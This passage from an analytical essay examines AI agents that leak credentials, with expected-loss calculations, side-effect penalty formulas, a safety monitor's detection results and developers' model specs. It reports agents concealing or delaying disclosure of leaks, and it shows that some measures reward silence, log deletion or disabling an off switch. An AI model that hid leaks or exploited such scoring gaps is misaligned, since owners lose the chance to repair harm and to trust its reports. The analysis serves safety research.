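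These servers were set up to attract thieves, and a key in the shop's build log is much harder to find, so ten seconds is a poor estimate of how long the owner has after a leak. But both cases show that a person has no time to intervene once an automated thief has found a credential, so the owner has to act before then.

### What each hour of delay costs

An invented example shows how the danger grows. Suppose a thief who used the shop's key would cause a loss of L = $50,000, and that the chance of this starts at about h = 0.02, or 2%, per hour. If the hourly chance stays the same for as long as nobody has struck, the probability that nobody has struck after t hours is e^(−ht). The expected loss is then

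L(1 − e^(−ht))

| Time the exposed key keeps working | Chance of theft | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.5% | $250 |
| 2 hours | 3.9% | $1,960 |
| 12 hours | 21.3% | $10,700 |
| 1 week | 96.5% | $48,300 |

The 12-hour row applies to a key that leaks at noon in a company that replaces its keys at midnight. The bottom row applies to a company that replaces keys only during a weekly maintenance window, which Help Net Security's sponsored article criticises as too slow.

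The expected loss depends heavily on h, which nobody knows. In the example, the thief takes 50 hours on average, so h is 0.02 per hour. If only one trusted contractor could open the log, h might be closer to 0.0005 per hour, and the expected loss after a week would fall to about $4,000. If the agent had posted the key on a public page that thieves check constantly, the average might be five minutes, which makes h 12 per hour. A thief would then have a 95% chance of using even a token that expires after 15 minutes, and the expected loss would be about $47,500.

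The formula also assumes that the thief takes everything at once. That suits a payout or a stolen customer list, but an AI bill keeps growing until someone revokes the key. If the thief runs up r dollars an hour after getting in, the expected loss is

r(t − (1 − e^(−ht))/h)

With r = $4,000 an hour, close to the $100,000 a day in Mandiant's cases, and h = 0.02 as before, a 12-hour delay costs about $5,300 and a 24-hour delay about $19,800. Doubling the delay nearly quadruples the loss because the thief is more likely to have got in and has had longer to spend.

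### When to revoke first

If the owner leaves the old key active while moving systems to the new one, those systems keep running, but anyone who has the leaked key can still use it. Revoking the old key first cuts off that access but breaks any system that still depends on the key. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* puts revocation first, while Help Net Security's sponsored article advises teams to find out which applications depend on the credential before they rotate it. Which advice is better depends on how much harm an outage would do.

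Suppose the switch takes two hours. With the original numbers, leaving the key active for that long has an expected cost of $1,960. If the shop loses $300 in profit for each hour the checkout is down, revoking the key first costs $600 and is clearly better. If it loses more than about $980 an hour, the owner would do better to switch first. If the single trusted contractor is the only outsider who could read the key, the expected cost of leaving it active is about $50, and there's little reason to take the checkout down.

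The owner can often avoid the choice by restricting what the old key can do. Removing its permission for payouts leaves the checkout working and takes away most of what a thief would want. If this reduces the possible loss from $50,000 to $5,000, two more hours of exposure cost about $200. Stripe also lets the owner limit a key to a list of permitted network addresses, which would reduce the chance of misuse.

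The calculation no longer applies once the logs show requests that nobody in the shop made, or once the key is on a public page. The owner should then revoke the key at once, unless the outage could do more damage than a thief, as it might in a hospital. If no system depends on the key any more, revoking it disrupts nothing.

### What short lifetimes change

A short-lived token limits the loss even if nobody notices the leak. In the example, the owner of a 15-minute token can expect to lose at most $250, and about half that if the leak happens at a random point in the token's life. To limit the loss as much with a permanent key, the owner would have to notice the leak and replace the key quickly. hrbrmstr recommends short-lived keys for this reason.

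Replacing such short-lived tokens by hand is impractical, so programs must fetch new ones automatically, which requires another way to authenticate. If they use a long-lived secret stored in the same file as the token, an agent that prints the file leaks far more than 15 minutes of access. As Infobae explains, Microsoft recommends "managed identities" where a service supports them, so that developers have no secret to store in the code.

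Replacing credentials more often also creates more chances to repeat Cloudflare's mistake. If each manual rotation had a 0.5% chance of causing an outage (another invented figure), a team that rotated weekly would have about a 23% chance of at least one outage in a year. Automation can lower the chance per rotation, and it gives the team a tested procedure to use after a real leak. After the Salesforce theft, Cloudflare began rotating the affected services' secrets weekly. After the R2 outage, it also stopped relying on hand-typed commands to rotate that service's credentials.

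Expiry doesn't help once a thief has used the token to gain access that outlasts it. The agent in Microsoft's case needed five minutes to start taking other secrets, so it could have finished well within the life of a 15-minute token. A short lifetime therefore works best with a narrow scope, which keeps a thief from creating accounts or reading a vault.

### Why the agent should report a leak at once

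The owner can't start any of these repairs until they know that the key has leaked. In the shop, the owner found the key in the build log after a week and needed two more hours to switch it, so the expected loss was about $48,300. If the agent had reported the leak immediately, the key would have been exposed only for the two-hour switch, and the expected loss would have been $1,960. On these numbers, an immediate report would have reduced the owner's expected loss by more than $46,000.

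Often only the agent can notice the leak. GitHub automatically scans public repositories for secrets, but a build log kept by another company may not be scanned at all. The payment service receives only valid requests. Even businesses with security staff can be slow to notice. Help Net Security's article on ARTEX reports that WorkOS, which provides software for developers, acknowledged detecting unauthorised requests late when a researcher's AI agent got into one of its internal applications in 2026.

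Agents can't be relied on to report leaks. In the NordLayer case, the coding assistant had been sending passwords to an outside service for three weeks before it told anyone, and the agents that Jha and colleagues tested left about half of their unsafe actions out of their final reports. Even when the final report does mention a leak, it may come too late. If an agent prints a key at the start of a long task and mentions it only in the closing summary, the owner loses hours in which they could have replaced the key.

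A useful report names the credential without repeating its value. It also includes when the leak happened, where the copy is, who can read it, and which other secrets were in the same output. Besides these details and the credential's permissions, the owner needs little else to decide whether to revoke the credential first. For the shop, the report could be one sentence: "At 14:10 I printed the live payment key in the build log, which eight contractors can open."

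An agent might send too many reports. If checking one costs the owner $10 and a prompt warning saves $46,000, a report is worth making even when the chance of a real exposure is only one in 4,600. But an owner who gets warnings every hour will stop reading them, just as people tire of approval prompts. Before reporting, the agent should check whether anyone outside the permitted group could read the output, provided this takes seconds and not hours.

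The owner should decide beforehand whether the agent should also revoke the key. Revoking it without permission could shut down the checkout on the busiest day of the year. For a test key, or one that only the agent uses, the owner might reasonably tell the agent to revoke it first and report afterwards.

### What a new key cannot put right

Replacing the shop's key stops anyone from using the old one, but a thief keeps any data already copied and can still use a leaked encryption key to decrypt old files in that data. If the data includes other credentials, each of them must also be replaced. In Microsoft's case, revoking the application's leaked secret would have shut the agent out of Key Vault, but any secret the agent had already read there would have kept working until its owner replaced it. An owner who replaces only the first leaked secret may leave more valuable ones exposed.

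Rotation also leaves in place any access that an intruder created, such as a new user or a second API key. HashiCorp gives this as a reason to act quickly. If the intruder could switch off or edit the logs, the owner may have to compare the account's current users, keys and permissions with an older list, or rebuild the account.

Some of the harm may have reached other people. After the theft of Microsoft's secrets, removing the malicious packages stopped new downloads, but anyone who had installed one still had it. Similarly, replacing the shop's payment key won't recall an email that a thief sent to its customers.

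Some keys can't be replaced. In an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet, the private key determines the wallet's address, and no company can make the network refuse it. If an agent leaks the key, the owner has to create a new wallet and move the money there before a thief takes it. A completed transfer is normally final. Anything the owner can't move, such as tokens locked until a certain date, remains exposed to theft, as does any payment a customer later sends to the old address.

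## How measures of side effects score a leaked credential

If an agent's reward depends only on whether the checkout works, both of the shop's runs get the same reward. A side effect is a change the task did not require, such as the copy of the key in the build log. A side-effect measure penalizes the agent for such changes, ideally without anyone having to list them all in advance.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the aim with a vase and an omelette. An agent can cross a room without breaking the vase in its way, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. At each step, their agent receives

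r − β × d

where r is the reward for the task, d is the distance between the present state of the world and a baseline state, and β sets how much that distance matters. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

The choice of baseline can create odd incentives. If the baseline is the state at the start, the agent is also penalized for changes that other people make. In one simulated test, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer, and agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase may collect the reward and then let the vase break. The shop's agent might similarly take the checkout down again after getting its reward. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with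 doing nothing at that one step, a baseline called stepwise inaction.

Tests of the measure used vases, boxes and sushi, so the scores below for the shop's key are extrapolations from published formulas, not experimental results.

### Relative reachability and the description of the key

Relative reachability charges an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is the expected value of γ^N if the agent takes the best route, where N is the number of steps and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent can never get there, R is 0. The penalty is

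d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where s is the present state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states y. States that become easier to reach earn the agent nothing.

Suppose the world has only two states, "secret" and "exposed", and the agent has just printed the key to the log. The score depends on what "secret" means. The table is for an agent that could replace the key in ten steps.

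| What "secret" means | Penalty if γ = 1 | Penalty if γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| This particular key is secret | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Some working key is secret | 0 | 0.048 |

Under the first description, the agent can never return to one of the two states, because outsiders can't unlearn the key. Under the second, it can return by rotating the key, so the leak gets no penalty when γ = 1, because the measure then penalizes only irreversible changes. The first description therefore treats a leak that the owner repairs within an hour the same as one that is never repaired, while the second ignores whatever a thief does before the repair.

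The second description also gives the same score to an agent that reports a leak and one that stays silent, because reachability depends on whether the agent could restore a secret key, for example by telling the owner, and not on whether it does. Under the stepwise baseline, staying silent counts as doing nothing, which always scores zero. Krakovna and colleagues recognise a similar weakness in the case of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car because it would have crashed anyway.

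A more detailed description of the state doesn't help, because it makes ordinary use irreversible too. Suppose the state also records how many requests are in the payment service's log, from 0 to 999. Each request makes one of those thousand counts unreachable, which adds a penalty of 0.001 when γ = 1. The penalty for the leak is still 0.5 if it comes first, so a setup that needs 500 requests gets the same penalty as the leak.

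The penalty for leaking many secrets is also too small. With three independent keys, there are eight combinations of secret and exposed. Leaking one key makes half of them unreachable, leaking two makes three quarters unreachable, and leaking all three makes seven eighths unreachable. The twentieth password in a configuration file would add about one millionth to the penalty, even if it gave access to the payroll. This is still better than an older measure, unreachability, which gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

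Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. The weights could make a payout key count for more than a key to a price list, but someone would still have to choose how to describe the states. Computing reachability between every pair of states is feasible only in tiny worlds.

### Attainable utility and the reward for silence

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent itself could achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

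Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

and the agent's reward for the step becomes

r − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where λ sets how cautious the agent is. The goals need not resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in their small test worlds five were enough to prevent side effects that nobody had specified.

Suppose the shop's agent has three auxiliary goals, such as issuing a refund, that all need the payment key and are each worth 10. If the agent prints the key in the log, its own copy still works and each goal is still worth 10, so the leak scores zero. A routine call that uses up a little of the month's quota scores slightly more than zero, so ordinary use gets a higher penalty than exposure.

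The agent loses something only when the owner revokes the key. If it reports the leak and the owner revokes the key for good, the values of all three goals fall to 0, and the raw penalty is 30. Dividing by 30 and multiplying by 0.67, the λ that Turner and colleagues used, gives a scaled penalty of 0.67. In most of their tests, the whole task was worth 1. If the owner supplies a new key after a delay and each value falls only to 8, the scaled penalty for reporting is still 0.13, compared with 0 for staying silent.

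The owner may later find the key in the log, but this risk barely lowers Q_i at the time of the leak, so it adds little to the agent's penalty. Q_i is calculated as if the agent will do whatever best serves goal i from then on, which could include deleting the log before the owner sees it. Turner and colleagues describe the same weakness with an agent that can disable its off switch. With their discount factor of 0.996, the formula gives that agent a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250.

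They fix this by simulating several steps in which the agent does nothing after its action. If the owner finds the key and revokes it within those steps, the measure penalizes the leak. But their simulations stopped at step nine, and the shop's owner took a week. Krakovna and colleagues propose comparing the two futures at every later step, with less weight on each successive step. This would penalize a leak that the owner discovers late, but not one that the owner never discovers.

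The method does better against active concealment. The penalty uses the absolute difference, so it also applies when an action leaves the agent better able to reach its goals than inaction would. Turner and colleagues chose this to penalize agents for avoiding correction. In their test, agents with this penalty and a simulated future left the off switch alone, while a version that penalized only losses disabled it. The penalty would also apply to deleting the log to save the key if the simulation ran long enough to include the discovery, but it would not apply to leaving the leak out of the final report.

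The absolute difference also penalizes an agent for widening a token's permissions to a wildcard, because the agent can then reach many more goals. Relative reachability does not penalize such gains. Krakovna and colleagues warn, though, that penalizing increases can also discourage changes that people want.

### Later measures that count other people

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to do tasks it may get later. This method probably wouldn't penalize the leak either, because the agent can still use an exposed key for later deployments. The leak would lower the reward only if the future tasks included something a thief could spoil, such as keeping the account's balance intact.

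A different approach counts the effects on others. *Be Considerate* (2021) adds to the agent's reward a term for the welfare and future agency of whoever acts after it. The score for a leaked credential then depends heavily on who is counted. Suppose a key leaks to eight contractors, giving them a power they didn't have before. If one of them steals $5,000 and the measure weighs everybody's money equally, the thief's gain cancels the owner's loss. For a lent credential, the measure should count the owner's interests but not a thief's. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), defines negative side effects by their effect on other agents' agency, so it requires a similar choice about which agents to count.

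Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, come closest to the problem of leaks. They study unrequested changes to what people know or believe, including the disclosure of private information. They also point out that the approaches of Krakovna and Turner consider only the agent's own future abilities, which is why a leak can escape the second measure altogether. When their robot finishes its task, it receives an extra reward proportional to

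E[V(h, s)]

where V(h, s) is the total reward a human can expect from state s after observing the events h. The average is over the goals and habits the human might have.

In Klassen and colleagues' simulated kitchen, a robot cooks, and then a human comes in who hasn't seen what it did. In one experiment, the robot can knock over a sign that warns of a wet floor. In another, it can leave a cupboard open, and the human finds expired food inside, eats it and falls ill. With the extra reward, the robot didn't leave the human any worse off in any of the five experiments. Without it, the human did worse in four of them and couldn't finish the task in one. These are small demonstrations, and the researchers wrote the possible human behaviour by hand.

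In the shop example, this measure sensibly rewards the agent for reporting the leak promptly. A prompt report lowers the owner's expected loss and, because it becomes part of h, raises the value of the state for the owner. This works only if the model of the world includes possible thieves and the owner's response to a warning. Klassen and colleagues say that finding the right distribution of human values is an important challenge.

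### The owner's utility as the measure

Zhang and Jiang don't need to infer whose interests count, because their definition of owner-harm names the owner. An action sequence is owner-harm if

U(s′) < U(s₀)

and one of the agent's actions helped cause the change. U is the owner's utility, s₀ is the state before the agent acts and s′ is the state afterwards.

Read literally, this counts too much as harm. Suppose the setup needs $4 of paid API calls, and the owner stops the run after the calls but before the checkout works. The owner is $4 poorer, so the agent counts as having done harm, even though it spent only what the job required.

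The definition also counts too little as harm. Suppose the finished checkout is worth $5,000 to the owner, and the agent leaks the key on the way and reports it at once. After subtracting the $4 and the expected loss of $1,960 from the earlier example, the owner is still $3,036 better off than before. Under the definition there is no harm, because the value of the task outweighs the damage.

Both results disappear if the agent's run is compared with a competent run of the same task at its expected cost. The $4 is then part of the baseline, and the leak counts as a loss of $1,960 whatever the checkout is worth. A run that stops halfway should be compared with a competent run that stopped at the same point.

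### Catching credential leaks in tests

Zhang and Jiang also tested Nous, a safety system that inspects an agent's actions and blocks harmful ones. It caught none of the three tasks they classed as credential leaks in AgentDojo, an independent benchmark of attacks through planted text, but all 28 in a set of scenarios they built themselves.

Chance alone can't explain the difference. A detector that catches 60% of leaks would miss three in a row about 6% of the time, but it would almost never catch 28 out of 28. The two sets test different things. The system's fixed rules look for recognisable credential patterns and particular commands, such as shell scripts, so they don't cover AgentDojo's attacks, which use ordinary application tools to send money or email. The system's own developer wrote the 28 scenarios after tuning the system and was the only person to label them. Zhang and Jiang call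 the results diagnostic, not an independent evaluation.

The AgentDojo category also doesn't closely match exposure. The task description lists only two credential leaks, changing a bank password and bypassing two-factor login, although the results include three. Changing a password can lock the owner out without revealing the old one.

Zhang and Jiang blame the rules because a language model with no special preparation caught 16 of AgentDojo's 27 attacks, while Nous caught 4. But this comparison favours the language model, because they showed it the attacker's planted instruction instead of the agent's tool call, and an instruction to steal something is easier to recognise than a plausible-looking payment.

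Their proposed remedy is more convincing. They want benchmarks to give every safety system a structured list of the owner's resources, whom the owner trusts with each one and which actions the owner has authorised. For a key, this list would show who may read it, and without that information no detector can tell an authorised disclosure from a leak. Supplying the information as unstructured text may not be enough. In a pilot with 12 tasks, adding the user's goal to the prompt lowered the detection rate from 14.8% to 8.3%, though 8.3% of 12 tasks is only one task.

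### An account with three entries

A simpler way to score the shop's agent is to measure three amounts separately. Ordinary consumption is what a competent run of the task would use. Repair is the time and money needed to fix any effects beyond that. Remaining risk is the expected loss from misuse that the repair doesn't prevent, including misuse before the owner revokes the key. None of the three includes the benefit of the task, so the value of a completed checkout can't offset a leak in the score.

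The figures below assume 400 calls at one cent each and $50 for an hour of the owner's time. They also use the earlier example of a key that could cost the shop $50,000, with a 2% chance of theft per hour.

| Run | Ordinary consumption | Repair cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout works, nothing leaks | $4 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent gets stuck in a loop and the owner buys more quota | $4 | $250 | $0 |
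| Agent leaks the key and reports it at once | $4 | $100 | $1,960 |
| Agent leaks the key and the owner finds it after a week | $4 | $300 | $48,300 |

The agent should be held responsible for the second and third amounts but not the first. Reporting a leak adds the cost of repairs but removes a much larger risk, so honesty no longer appears to cause the loss, as it did under attainable utility.

Adding the entries into one total would hide how much less certain the risk is than the repair cost. The owner can check the repair cost against hours worked, but the risk estimate depends on a guess about thieves, so it is more honest to give it as a range.

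A leak that nobody finds still gets no score under this account. Leaving out the $4, a reported leak costs the agent $2,060 and one found after a week costs $48,600. An agent trained to minimise its expected charge would do better to stay silent if the chance of discovery were below about 4%. Whoever scores the agent therefore has to search the logs independently, and may need to charge more for an unreported leak than the loss it caused.

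The account also loses the main advantage of the earlier measures, which Krakovna and Turner intended to prevent damage that no designer had thought of. It requires someone to know in advance that secrecy is worth protecting. That seems an acceptable limitation for credentials, since owners know which keys they have lent. A general measure could still cover unforeseen damage.

### What developers tell their models

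OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists controlling side effects as one way to limit the harm from mistakes. It calls for extra care with tool calls whose effects are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise expects a model to fill in missing details of a task "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

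Printing a key in a shared log is like sending an email, because nobody can recall the copies. But `printenv` only displays information, so an agent watching for commands that delete or overwrite things could easily consider it safe. As with relative reachability, whether the effect is reversible also depends on whether the agent considers this particular key or having any secret key. Listing exposure explicitly would settle both points.

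The *Model Spec* is clearer about planted instructions. By default, text that arrives through a tool has no authority, so if a GitHub issue contains an instruction to publish a token, the model should not follow it.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic sets out the values it wants its general-access Claude models to have. It generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and asks Claude to put safety and ethics, including honesty, ahead of helpfulness when they conflict. An agent that followed this would report a leak even if doing so interrupted the task.

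Anthropic also says that firm rules work better than judgment when mistakes are serious enough that predictability matters, or when having no firm commitment would invite manipulation. Credentials often meet both conditions, because the owner can't undo an exposure and attackers plant text to persuade agents to expose secrets. By this reasoning, "never print a secret where someone without permission could read it" is a good candidate for a rule, while choosing between revoking a leaked key at once and keeping the checkout running needs judgment.

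Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.
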